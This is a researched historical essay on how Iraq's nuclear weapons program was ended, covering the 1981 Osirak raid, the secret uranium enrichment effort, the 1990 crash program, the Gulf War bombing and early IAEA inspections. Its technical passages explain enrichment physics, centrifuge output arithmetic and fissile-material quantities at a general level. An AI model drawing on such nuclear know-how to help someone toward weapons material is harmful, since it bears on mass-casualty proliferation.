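# How Iraq's nuclear weapons program was ended by force and inspection

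## Iraq's nuclear program before 1981 and the bombing of the Osirak reactor

From the 1970s until 1991, Iraq under Saddam Hussein worked toward a nuclear weapon, loosely at first and later in a large secret program, but never built one. Israel bombed Iraq's French-supplied reactor in June 1981. A US-led coalition bombed its nuclear sites in the 1991 Gulf War, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, and international inspectors then spent years finding and destroying what the bombs had missed. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, largely over weapons programs that no longer existed. Iraq gave up its nuclear program because outsiders forced it to, so the case offers a rare chance to examine what bombing, defeat and inspection each contributed. People most often cite the 1981 raid, but the evidence that it worked is weaker than its reputation suggests.

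### What a bomb needs and what inspectors checked

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, whose atoms split readily enough to sustain an explosive chain reaction. In practice, that means highly enriched uranium (HEU) or plutonium. Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the isotope that splits easily. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is difficult because the two isotopes are chemically almost identical and differ only slightly in mass. Uranium counts as highly enriched when it is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and weapons generally use about 90 percent.

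Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. Technicians must then dissolve the irradiated uranium and separate out the plutonium behind heavy shielding, a step called reprocessing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, uses a rule of thumb for how much material a first bomb might take. In *Safeguards and Tamuz* (1981), Gruemm, who then ran the agency's inspections, gives the amount as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU).

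Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) from its start in 1970, and so had promised not to build nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the checks by which the IAEA confirms that declared nuclear material stays in civilian use. At the time, a state declared its material and the sites that held it, and inspectors counted the material and checked the count against the declaration. This could detect theft from a known stock, but inspectors did not look for undeclared sites, so they had little chance of finding a secret stock. Routine checks also did not cover Iraq's declared yellowcake, a concentrate made from uranium ore, which would come under safeguards only when Iraq purified it.

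### From the Soviet reactor to the French contract

The Soviet Union supplied Iraq's first reactor under a deal that followed the Iraqi coup of 1958. The United Nations' *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations* (1983) dates the reactor's start to 1967. The 2-megawatt reactor stood at Tuwaitha, a research center about 25 kilometers from Baghdad, and was too small to matter much for weapons.

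The Baath Party seized power in 1968, with Saddam as deputy to the new president. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors* (Pauly 2025), around 1973 Saddam reorganized Iraq's atomic energy commission and told a group of scientists to explore the whole fuel cycle, from ore to reprocessing. Pauly calls this hedging, meaning that Iraq was acquiring the means to build a bomb without having decided to build one.

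Iraq and France began talks around the end of 1974. Iraq asked for a gas-cooled graphite reactor, which would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year, according to *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* (Reiter, 2005). France refused but agreed in 1975 to supply a research reactor instead, and the two governments signed the contract in 1976. Iraq also asked Italy for a reprocessing plant but settled for laboratories, which included "hot cells", shielded rooms for handling radioactive material.

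Saddam spoke openly about wanting an Arab atomic weapon. In September 1975 he called the French purchase "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", and in a 1978 speech he said that the Arab nation should have the capability to make a bomb. On March 27, 1979, he privately told senior Baathists that Iraq would get a weapon from "our Soviet friends" and use it to cancel out Israel's nuclear threats, as Brands recounts in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011). He said Iraq would then fight a long war of attrition for the land that Arab states had lost in 1967.

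It is less clear what Saddam ordered. Pauly describes a meeting in late 1979 at which the director of the Tuwaitha center told leading scientists that Saddam wanted a more "strategic" direction, which they took to mean weapons. In Reiter's account, Saddam himself ordered them that December to break the treaty and build a bomb. That account relies on the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi scientist whose reliability several colleagues and inspectors dispute, so Pauly's vaguer account is safer to rely on.

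Neither version produced much of a program. The regime jailed Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior scientist, in 1979, and then jailed Jafar Dhia Jafar, its leading nuclear physicist, who had complained about the arrest. War with Iran began in September 1980 and drained the budget. In *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources including interviews with Jafar, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) calls the pursuit of a weapon on the eve of the Israeli attack "both directionless and disorganized".

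### Osirak as a route to a bomb

The French called the reactor Osirak, after their Osiris design, and the Iraqis called it Tammuz-1. Its core sat in a pool of ordinary water, which cooled it and slowed the neutrons, and researchers could expose samples to radiation in and around the core. Reiter gives its power as 70 megawatts, as does Ramberg in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* (2012), while the United Nations experts give 40. The higher figure is the rating of the French original, and Reiter explains in a note that a heavy-water tank attached to the Iraqi core would have limited its power to 40.

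France delivered only one load of fuel, in 1980. Its 39 assemblies held about 12 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93 percent, and diverting it was the most direct route to a bomb. But this was less than half of what the IAEA estimated a bomb would require, and removing the fuel would have left Iraq with a reactor that could not run. Gruemm planned inspections every two weeks once more fuel arrived. His reassurance covered only the French fuel, but United Nations experts also counted about 15 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 80 percent for the Soviet reactor. Together the two stocks were close to enough for one bomb, and Iraqi planners tried to combine them in 1990.

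Making plutonium would have taken much more work. Fuel enriched to 93 percent contains little uranium-238, so it produces almost no plutonium by itself. Gruemm worked out that operators could produce the most plutonium by removing the reflector elements (parts that bounce neutrons back into the core), putting 15 to 20 elements of natural or depleted uranium among the fuel, and surrounding the core with a blanket of more uranium.

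Estimates of the yield vary widely. Reiter collected most of those below, including one by Jeremy Tamsett, whose 2004 article Reiter considers the best-argued defense of the raid. The last column is 8 kilograms divided by each estimate.

| Estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to 8 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, no blanket | 1 kg | 8 years |
| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 4 years |
| French | 4 kg | 2 years |
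| Israeli | 8 kg | 1 year |
| CIA, with blanket | 10 kg | about 10 months |
| Gruemm, best arrangement | 8 to 16 kg | 6 to 12 months |
| Tamsett | 25 kg | about 4 months |

Gruemm's figure depends on several full cores of fuel a year, all of it from France. The CIA's figure of 10 kilograms depends on a blanket that the agency judged Iraq could hardly have built without the French or the IAEA noticing. The fast routes would therefore have been hard to hide. Reiter cites an estimate that producing enough plutonium for one bomb would have required about 1,200 separate movements of radioactive rods, each weighing up to 20 kilograms, in and out of a clear pool. French technicians worked at the site daily and were to stay until 1989. France had also pledged to withhold fuel if it found misuse.

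Critics of the inspectors had some good points. Roger Richter, a former inspector, complained in *Testimony from a former safeguards inspector* (1981) that Iraq got notice of every visit and that all its inspectors since 1976 had been Soviet or Hungarian nationals. Iraq kept inspectors out for several months after an air raid in 1980. The cameras meant to watch the core between visits did not yet exist, because the reactor had not started and the detailed inspection plan was still unwritten. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed through the 1980 closure and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel, which seems right but only partly answers the criticisms.

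The Israeli physicist Yuval Ne'eman raised a harder objection. He thought the inspections were sound but pointed out that a state could leave the treaty on three months' notice. Gruemm conceded that detection deters only if punishment follows, and he would not guarantee that it would. Still, if Iraq had expelled everyone, it would have lost its only source of reactor fuel, so it could have kept whatever was already on the site but made little more.

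France was meanwhile trying to reduce even that stock. In the late 1970s it had developed a fuel called Caramel, enriched to only about 7 percent, which it offered to supply instead. Iraq refused, and the first load France shipped was enriched to 93 percent. Reiter argues that Caramel would have hindered both the uranium and plutonium routes to a bomb. It would certainly have ended the supply of bomb-ready uranium, but his claim about plutonium is shakier because low-enriched fuel contains far more uranium-238, which turns into plutonium when it absorbs neutrons in a reactor.

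### Sabotage, a divided cabinet and the raid

Israel had been watching Iraq's nuclear program since 1974. It raised its concerns with the French government in 1977 and approached Iran that year about joint strikes on Iraq's nuclear sites, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Iran, still under the Shah, was not interested. After a cabinet meeting in 1978, Israeli officials had instructions to "delay the Iraqi nuclear program by all possible means".

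In April 1979 saboteurs blew up part of a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, damaging but not destroying the reactor core that was awaiting shipment there. Bombs also hit the offices of French and Italian suppliers. Three people working for the program, an Egyptian engineer and two Iraqis, were murdered. Ramberg treats the killings as part of Israel's campaign, while Reiter says only that Israeli agents may have been responsible. France delivered the reactor anyway. Ramberg thinks losing the core would have delayed Iraq by years, and that the killings made no material difference.

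Iran struck first from the air. Days after Iraq invaded in September 1980, Iranian jets attacked Tuwaitha but hit only secondary buildings.

On October 14, 1980, Prime Minister Menachem Begin asked his security cabinet to approve an attack on the reactor. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and the head of military intelligence, Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who doubted that Iraq could build a bomb, that the strike would succeed, or that Israel could withstand the political consequences. Begin feared a second Holocaust and wanted to act before the reactor started up, because bombing it after that might spread radioactivity. The cabinet approved the attack.

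On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s carrying 16 bombs flew through Jordanian and Saudi airspace, escorted by six F-15s. The attack lasted less than two minutes. United Nations experts found that at least three bombs had hit the reactor building; one tore a hole in the containment structure, and another went through the hole and exploded inside. Ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian died. The attack destroyed Iraq's means of making plutonium in quantity, but the reactor's weapons-grade uranium fuel survived. Most of it lay in the pool of a smaller companion reactor, which the bombs missed, and in November inspectors counted all 39 assemblies.

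In Resolution 487, the UN Security Council (1981) strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The Council's voting record for June 19 lists all 15 members in favor, including the United States. According to Palquest, an online reference work, the Council also called on Israel to refrain from further attacks and held that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council imposed no sanctions. Begin told CBS News that the attack would be "a precedent for every future government in Israel".

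### Whether the raid slowed Iraq down

Condemnation faded, and the raid came to be viewed favorably. In 2002 Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated that it had delayed Iraq's nuclear program by as much as 15 years. In *Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981*, Fields quotes Bill Clinton as later saying that it had kept Saddam from developing nuclear power.

Reiter disagrees. He argues that the reactor was unlikely to have yielded a bomb, because it made plutonium poorly, inspectors or French staff would probably have noticed any attempt to make a weapon, and France would then have cut off the fuel. He also thinks the attack made Saddam more determined to build a bomb. Saddam brought Jafar back from detention in September 1981 and told him that the goal was now a weapon, built in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the NPT so that inspectors could keep confirming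 that no weapons work was going on at the ruined reactor. Braut-Hegghammer goes further, arguing that the attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before.

Reiter's most quoted evidence is that the program had 400 scientists and $400 million before the attack, and 7,000 scientists and $10 billion afterward. These figures deserve caution because they come from Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. Reiter reports in another note that David Albright, a former inspector who had written an article with Hamza, came to think Hamza exaggerated. The starting figure for staff is plausible, since the United Nations experts estimated that Tuwaitha employed around 500 people before the raid. But that was the staff of the whole research center, including people who worked on isotopes for medicine and farming. The later figures are undated, and the $10 billion may be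 a running total. The numbers support the claim that Iraq's effort was far larger by the end of the 1980s, but they cannot show how much of the growth the raid caused. Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, found that the program made little progress for years after the raid.

The raid's defenders base their case on that slowness. Tamsett argues that the loss of Osirak pushed Iraq from plutonium to uranium enrichment, which proved too hard to finish by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer calls the raid's effects "mixed" but agrees that the new route was more difficult and took longer. Pauly adds that after the raid Saddam told his scientists to avoid sensitive foreign help that might alert intelligence agencies, which ruled out both plutonium and large-scale enrichment with gas centrifuges (fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes). A British telegram of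 December 1981, summarized in the NonPro Archive's *Pages 28-29 from FCO 84179* (2023), describes slow talks with France over a replacement reactor, with the Iraqis unsure of the site and the fuel. France eventually declined to rebuild Osirak.

Tamsett's argument rests on a questionable estimate of how much plutonium the reactor could produce. His figure of 25 kilograms a year is more than three times the Israeli estimate. If the true figure was nearer 2, with French technicians watching, the raid destroyed a reactor that gave Iraq little chance of getting plutonium for a bomb. Reiter also points out that by 1991 Iraqi scientists had still not solved several problems of bomb design, including the explosive lenses that compress the core. These problems would have delayed a plutonium bomb too.

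The fuel might be a better argument for the raid. A reactor that ran through the 1980s would have needed regular deliveries, and French management was due to end in 1989, a year before Iraq tried to divert the uranium it had. That attempt would have looked more dangerous if Iraq had held several loads of fuel. But this argument depends on whether France would have insisted on supplying low-enriched Caramel fuel without the raid, which is unknown.

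The critics' case also has a weakness. Lewis (2005), in *Osirak Revisited*, writes that Iraqi scientists unanimously deny that Osirak was part of a secret weapons program. But they are describing their own past work, and Saddam's statements from 1975 on show that he wanted the reactor to lead to a bomb. He might well have started a serious program at some point in the 1980s even without the Israeli attack. Lewis is more convincing when he presents the choice as one between two risks, a plutonium reactor under safeguards and a clandestine enrichment program, and says he would prefer the reactor.

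On balance, Braut-Hegghammer's mixed verdict fits the evidence best. The raid probably delayed Iraq's program by making a weapon harder to build, but it did not stop the program. It also led to the loss of foreign monitoring and a firmer Iraqi decision to build a weapon. She estimates that Iraq would most likely have had nuclear weapons in the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, so any delay was useful mainly because he started a war that brought in much larger forces.

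### The precedent and Iran

The argument revived in June 2025, when Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Fields warned soon afterward that Iran might take its program underground, as Iraq had done. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the program, but in February 2026 his own envoy let slip that some of it had survived, according to Goudsouzian and al-Marashi (2026) in *For Iran’s Regime, Better to Take a Beating than Capitulate*. Another US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, followed in 2026, and Schmitt (2026), in *Strategic Attack on Iran*, judged airpower "both essential and insufficient". On the raid's anniversary, Domnitch (2026), in *June 7 1981*, restated Begin's doctrine that Israel will keep hostile states in the region from getting nuclear weapons. By then Iran had counted 17 US and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities and was calling for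 "zero tolerance" of them, according to *Iran demands ‘zero-tolerance’ on nuclear strikes* (2026) by PressTV, the Iranian state broadcaster. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, sees Iran's nuclear doctrine shifting from calculated latency, in which a state keeps the ability to build a bomb in reserve, to calculated ambiguity. The case for bombing is weaker than it was in 1981, since Iraq had one vulnerable reactor, while Iran had many sites and far more expertise. Ramberg argued in 2012 that unless the bombed country openly gives up its program, inspectors have to eliminate what remains on the ground, or the attackers must be ready to strike again.

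## The secret enrichment program and how close it came by January 1991

Iraq's scientists, ordered to work in secret and avoid conspicuous foreign help, turned to enriching uranium at home. They had ample raw material. The IAEA's *Fourth consolidated report of the Director General* (1997) lists more than 560 tonnes of yellowcake that Iraq bought from Portugal and Niger between 1980 and 1982, plus 24 tonnes of uranium dioxide from Brazil. Iraq told the agency about most of the yellowcake but did not disclose the Brazilian material or one of the two lots from Niger.

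Iraq also continued some work on plutonium. Once it was clear that France would not rebuild Osirak, Iraq approved a plan in late 1984 to build its own reactor, but the money went to enrichment and the plan never got past design studies. Between 1988 and 1990, chemists at Tuwaitha separated about 5 grams of plutonium from fuel irradiated in the Soviet reactor. The separation broke Iraq's safeguards agreement, but the amount was far short of the 8 kilograms a bomb might take.

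### PC-3 and the team at Rashdiya

In January 1982 the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission set up an office for enrichment research with at most several hundred staff, according to *Nuclear*, a report by the Iraq Survey Group, the US-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion. The office studied a range of methods, but Iraq took few serious steps toward building an industry until near the end of its war with Iran in 1988. Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors* recounts that the commission's vice chairman nonetheless told Saddam in April 1985 that the program would meet its objectives by 1990, apparently without consulting the commission's other leaders.

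In April 1987 the commission divided the work into groups. Group 1 worked on gaseous diffusion, which enriches uranium by forcing a uranium gas through porous barriers. Group 2 worked on electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS), which uses magnets, and Group 3 provided support. Group 4, which was to develop the weapon itself, followed a year later.

Group 1 soon left and in August 1987 moved to Rashdiya, on the outskirts of Baghdad, where it began working on gas centrifuges and answered directly to Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law, who ran military industry. By January 1989 Kamel had also taken over the other three groups, which Jafar now led under the code name Petrochemical Project 3 (PC-3). The centrifuge team had its own management and budget and, Iraq later said, its own files, although accounts of PC-3 often include it.

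*An Overview of the IAEA Action Team Activities in Iraq*, by Dillon and Baute, who had both led the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq, puts the cost of the whole effort at "certainly in excess of three billion dollars". This is a minimum, so it does not rule out the $10 billion that Reiter quotes, but it is the safer figure. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that several thousand people worked on the program by early 1991.

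### EMIS and why Iraq chose it

In EMIS, operators vaporize a uranium compound, give the uranium atoms an electric charge, and accelerate the resulting ions through a vacuum between the poles of a large magnet. The magnetic field bends each ion's path into a circle of radius r = √(2mV/q)/B, where m is the ion's mass, q its charge, V the accelerating voltage and B the strength of the field. Only the mass differs between the two isotopes, so the radius for uranium-238 is √(238/235) times that for uranium-235, or about 0.6 percent larger. After half a turn at a radius of one meter, the two beams land a little over a centimeter apart, and separate collectors catch them.

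Electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) can enrich uranium a great deal in a single pass, but its beams carry very little material and its magnets use a lot of electricity. The United States used EMIS for its first uranium bomb, then switched to cheaper methods. According to the IAEA, Iraqi planners left centrifuges and lasers out of their original strategy because both were technically harder and needed equipment under export controls. Iraq could hope to make EMIS equipment itself, and its government could accept the inefficiency because it had oil money and no interest in selling reactor fuel.

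Iraq planned two identical plants, one at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, and the other farther north at Al Sharqat. Each would have 70 large separators to enrich natural uranium to about 20 percent and 20 smaller ones to enrich it further to 93 percent. Each plant was designed to produce 15 kilograms of HEU a year, for a total of 30. Dillon and Baute give a lower total of about 20 kilograms, which they consider enough for one weapon a year. They do not explain the difference, but the lower figure looks more realistic because none of the development separators at Tuwaitha ever exceeded 20 percent of its design capacity.

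Dillon and Baute estimate that feeding the two plants uranium enriched to 4 percent, instead of natural uranium, would have more than tripled their output, to over 60 kilograms a year, enough for three weapons. A separator can handle only a limited stream of ions, so it collects more uranium-235 in a year when more of those ions are uranium-235. In natural uranium about one atom in 140 is uranium-235, compared with one in 25 in uranium enriched to 4 percent.

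Iraq never found a way to make that feed. Gaseous diffusion was supposed to supply five tonnes a year, but engineers failed to copy a British compressor, and many of the barrier tubes broke. Iraq scaled down the diffusion program in 1987. It took up chemical methods for the same purpose in 1988, but they never got beyond the laboratory.

The separators produced very little enriched uranium. By Iraq's account, which the IAEA found consistent with PC-3's records, those at Tuwaitha made 640 grams at an average enrichment of 7.2 percent, and those at Tarmiya made 685 grams at 3 percent. This material contained about 67 grams of uranium-235 in total and could not have been used in a weapon.

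### The main sites in January 1991

The table draws mostly on the IAEA's findings. The last column also uses the Iraq Survey Group's description of the bomb damage.

| Site | Purpose | State in January 1991 | 1991 bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Jesira | Uranium compounds to feed EMIS | Built; one of its two plants idle since February 1990 | Heavily damaged |
| Tarmiya | EMIS | 8 of 90 separators partly working | Heavily damaged |
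| Al Sharqat | EMIS | About 80 percent built, no separators | Heavily damaged |
| Al Atheer | Weapon development and production | Partly built; main uranium workshops unfinished | Damaged |
| Rashdiya | Centrifuge development | One machine working on a test stand | Not hit |
| Al Furat | Centrifuge production | Two main buildings under construction | Not hit |

The parts of the program were badly matched. The plant at Al Jesira could make 105 tonnes a year of uranium tetrachloride, the compound that EMIS used. Tarmiya at full power would have needed only 3 tonnes, and a pilot unit at Tuwaitha could already supply more than that. The Al Jesira plant ran for 72 hours in February 1990, closed for repairs and never reopened. The IAEA says it sat idle because Iraq had built it long before Tarmiya needed its product, but that does not explain why it was so large.

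### The centrifuge and its arithmetic

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas in a cylinder. The rotation pushes the heavier molecules, which contain uranium-238, toward the wall more strongly, so the gas near the middle becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. One machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect many in a cascade, in which each stage passes its enriched gas to the next.

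The team at Rashdiya began in 1987 with an old American centrifuge design from published papers and got stuck. In the summer of 1988 it set aside the rule about avoiding foreigners and sought outside help. H & H, a German company that already supplied machine tools to Iraq's arms industry, introduced the team to former employees of MAN, a firm that had helped develop centrifuges for the European enrichment company Urenco. The former employees gave Iraq advice and Urenco drawings, and one of them sold it about 50 rotors, the cylinders that spin inside a centrifuge. By mid-1990 the team had a machine enriching uranium on a test stand.

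Engineers measure the work of enrichment in separative work units (SWU). The prototype managed 1.9 SWU a year, which Dillon and Baute round to 2. They also give a rule of thumb: producing 1 kilogram of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 200 SWU. So each machine was worth about 2/200 of a kilogram, or 10 grams, a year:

- 1 machine: 2 SWU a year, or 1 kilogram of HEU in a century
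- 50 machines: 100 SWU a year, or half a kilogram
- 1,000 machines: 2,000 SWU a year, or 10 kilograms

In late 1990, Iraq planned a cascade of 50 centrifuges. Starting from natural uranium, it would have needed 50 years to make the 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that the IAEA assumes a first bomb requires.

Uranium that is already highly enriched takes far less work to bring to weapons grade, because nearly all the work goes into removing the bulk of the uranium-238 at the start. By the standard formula, enriching it from 80 percent to 93 percent takes only about 1 SWU per kilogram. Fifty machines, if they worked, could do that for a bomb's worth of material within months. Iraq had highly enriched uranium in the fuel of its research reactors, under IAEA safeguards.

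### The crash program of 1990

Soon after the invasion of Kuwait in August 1990, Hussein Kamel ordered his scientists to make a bomb from that fuel. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, he wanted one in six months. Iraq kept this secret until 1995.

The fuel held almost 50 kilograms of HEU: 12 kilograms from France, about 33 kilograms at 80 percent for the Soviet reactor, and the rest at 36 percent. The Soviet reactor figure was more than twice what United Nations experts had counted there earlier. The planners wanted to begin with fresh or lightly used fuel because it was not very radioactive. The IAEA calculated that this fuel would have yielded about 26 kilograms before losses in processing. That is barely above the agency's figure of 25 kilograms for one bomb, so Iraq could have expected only one. The heavily used fuel held about 14 kilograms more at 80 percent, but extracting it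 would have been harder and more wasteful.

In little more than three months, chemists at Tuwaitha designed and built a small plant to dissolve the fuel and recover the uranium, and in December they tested it with natural uranium. Iraqi officials later told the IAEA that the plant was ready for the fuel in early January 1991 and that they had asked Kamel for permission to start, but he did not give it. Workers had removed the end caps from three fuel elements and gone no further. IAEA inspectors had checked the whole fuel stock on November 19 and 20, when the plant was already under construction elsewhere on the site, and found nothing missing.

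The rest of the plan was less advanced. Rashdiya had not finished a single machine for the cascade and lacked the imported parts to do so. The IAEA called the goal of running 50 within six months utopian. Group 4 had cast only small test pieces of natural uranium, because the furnaces it needed had not arrived. Iraq said that it had never tested a complete implosion assembly, the set of explosives that compresses the core, and the IAEA could not check this. Iraq also had no obvious way to deliver a bomb. Group 4's 1988 design was too heavy for Iraq's missiles, and with an existing missile Iraq would have had to accept a range of 300 kilometers.

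The IAEA concluded that Iraq could have turned the uranium from the fresh and lightly used fuel into metal by mid-1991, and that the shortcut would have brought a first weapon forward by two years. This seems fair, but it concerns the material rather than a working device, which was never likely by February or March 1991, six months after the order.

### Whether Iraq would have had a bomb in the 1990s

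Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would have had a bomb in the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. According to Pauly, Gudrun Harrer reached much the same conclusion about the decade as a whole. Kamel started the crash program only after the invasion, so the estimate has to rest on EMIS and centrifuges.

The IAEA thought Iraq would have needed extraordinary luck to produce 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at Tarmiya before 1994. It projected that with Al Sharqat running as well, Iraq might have reached a capacity of 30 kilograms a year around 1995. The agency also thought Iraq would probably have had 1,000 centrifuges by the end of 1994 if it had kept up its pace. If Iraq had then added 500 a year, the centrifuges would have produced about 140 kilograms by the end of 2000.

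All these dates assume that the work would go to plan, which it rarely had. The vice chairman had promised success by 1990, and PC-3 was aiming for a first weapon in 1991, but Iraq had only 8 of the 180 planned separators, and none fully worked. If both EMIS plants had run at only a fifth of their design capacity, as the development separators had, they would have made about 6 kilograms a year, or enough for one bomb every four years. The IAEA thought Al Furat could have made perhaps 5,000 centrifuges a year, but Iraq had produced only about 8 kilograms of the gas they enrich and had not begun building a plant to make more.

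Braut-Hegghammer gives the best account of why this happened. She argues that dictators like Saddam weaken state institutions to keep power for themselves, which leaves them unable to plan, carry out and review complicated technical projects. This view is compatible with her forecast of success within five years if a badly run program can still succeed with enough money and time. Hymans, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, found that of the six countries that had started a dedicated weapons project since 1970 and failed, only Iraq had made much progress.

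The centrifuge is the strongest evidence for her view. Rashdiya went from nothing to a working prototype in three years, mostly because of help from the Germans. Further progress depended on foreign suppliers, and the supply was insecure even before Iraq invaded Kuwait, since German customs had seized centrifuge parts at Frankfurt airport. In August 1990 the Security Council imposed an embargo, which held up much of the equipment for Al Atheer and the machinery to make rotors in Iraq. Without the invasion there would have been no embargo, and Iraq would probably have kept buying.

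The judgment that Iraq would have had a bomb in the 1990s seems right, though the second half of the decade is more plausible than the middle. In January 1991 Iraq was still several years away if it relied on its own enrichment, and perhaps a year or two away if it used the shortcut. The shorter estimate depends heavily on how far Group 4 had got with the weapon, which the IAEA could never fully establish.

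### The air campaign

The United States went to war knowing that Iraq wanted a bomb but with a poor understanding of how it was trying to build one. On November 22, 1990, President George H. W. Bush warned that people who measured Saddam's timetable in years "may be seriously underestimating" the threat, as Dombey recalled in the London Review of Books (1991). In an analysis during the crisis, the Washington Institute argued that Iraq could turn its French fuel into a crude device, small enough to carry by truck, within a few months. Kamel had in fact ordered something similar, though his plan also needed the Soviet fuel. The institute admitted that Washington did not know the full extent of what Iraq had achieved.

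Bombing began on January 17, 1991, partly to damage Iraq's ability to make nuclear weapons. Tuwaitha was the obvious target and took several attempts. On January 19, a force of 56 F-16s sent to drop unguided bombs on it and other targets in Baghdad met heavy air defenses and lost two aircraft, according to Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*. F-117 stealth aircraft failed three days later, then kept returning for about a month.

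The Persian Gulf War Illnesses Task Force's *Intelligence Related to Possible Sources of Radioactive Contamination* (2000) lists 22 sites with some part in Iraq's nuclear weapons program or its work on radiological weapons, and the bombing campaign damaged at least 13 of them. At Tuwaitha, bombs hit the research reactors, apparently without spreading contamination beyond the compound. They also wrecked the building with the new uranium recovery plant and another where Iraq meant to turn the plant's product into metal. This was the most useful result of the bombing, since the recovery plant was apparently ready to start, but it was accidental because the planners did not know that the crash program existed.

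They did not know about Rashdiya either, and no bomb fell on it. Al Furat escaped because the Pentagon had taken it for an ordinary industrial plant, a spokesman admitted in the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Nuclear Site Never Hit, U.S. Says* (1991). He said the attack on Al Atheer had "neutralized" it, but inspectors still had to demolish its main buildings in 1992. The campaign therefore hit EMIS hardest, which was slow and wasteful, and did not hit the centrifuge sites, although the IAEA thought Iraq would almost certainly choose centrifuges if it started again.

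All of the reactor fuel survived as well. Iraqi engineers salvaged parts of the recovery plant and redesigned it for Tarmiya, which had suffered less damage than Tuwaitha. The new design is dated June 8, 1991, more than three months after the fighting stopped. The IAEA inferred that Iraq dropped the crash program only when it realized the fuel would leave the country. The first shipment left that November.

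## Inspection and dismantlement from 1991 to 1998

The reactor fuel left Iraq under the ceasefire terms, which the Security Council set out in Resolution 687 on April 3, 1991, and Iraq accepted three days later. Iraq agreed to give up nuclear weapons, any material that could go into them, and the research and factories used to develop and make them. It also agreed to let inspectors find and destroy whatever it had.

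The resolution gave Iraq 15 days to declare everything and the IAEA 45 days to plan how to destroy or remove it. Once the Council approved the plan, the agency had another 45 days to carry it out. Within 120 days of the resolution, the agency also had to propose a scheme of ongoing monitoring and verification, the long-term inspections meant to stop Iraq from rebuilding. The Council approved the removal plan on June 17, so the deadline was August 1, 1991, but the last fuel did not leave Iraq until February 1994.

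The Council's main leverage was oil. It kept the embargo of August 1990 and tied the end of the ban on oil exports to disarmament. By early 1997 Iraq had forgone more than $100 billion in revenue, according to the Washington Institute's *Dismantling Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1997). That is over thirty times the minimum cost of the nuclear program, although the dispute also covered chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq also risked renewed bombing if it broke the ceasefire.

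### The Action Team and UNSCOM

Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, set up the Action Team on April 15. According to Thorne (1992) in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, the team started with a leader, three senior professionals, two clerical staff and an empty office. For each mission it borrowed inspectors from the agency's safeguards department and enrichment and weapons specialists from member states.

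UNSCOM, the UN commission responsible for dismantling Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programs, also had to give the IAEA "assistance and cooperation" on nuclear inspections, a phrase that *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) calls vague at best. It also designated the undeclared sites that the IAEA would inspect. Designating sites mattered more, because Iraq at first declared almost none of the places that turned out to be important.

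### From an empty declaration to the July admission

On April 18 Iraq declared that it had no weapons material and no relevant facilities. The IAEA objected the next day because its inspectors had counted Iraq's highly enriched uranium the previous November. On April 27 Iraq sent a longer list that included the material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a yellowcake plant at Al Qaim. The list left out both EMIS plants, the centrifuge sites and Al Atheer.

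The first mission began on May 15 with 34 inspectors. They found Tuwaitha in ruins, with a direct hit on every important building. They quickly located the fuel. At the height of the bombing, Iraqis had moved the part that was highly enriched and irradiated and buried it in pits on farmland, and they readily showed the inspectors where.

The rest of the site was more suspicious. Someone had stripped the wrecked buildings of equipment, damaged some of them further after the bombing and scattered debris from elsewhere. At Tarmiya, which Iraq described as a transformer factory, inspectors noticed a huge power supply and many identical electrical cabinets, neither of which made sense for such a plant.

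The inspectors then identified the program with outside help. Veterans of the American wartime electromagnetic isotope separation (EMIS) project studied the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya. Reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis near Tuwaitha digging up discs, which were EMIS magnets, immediately after the inspectors had left.

The second mission, which began on June 22, became a search for the equipment. Iraqi officials kept the team out of an army camp where it had been taken, and when they relented three days later, the equipment was gone. Three days after that, the team arrived unannounced at another camp. While the Iraqis argued at the front gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others followed it by car through village markets and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles, many with their loads only partly covered. Iraqi personnel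 fired warning shots.

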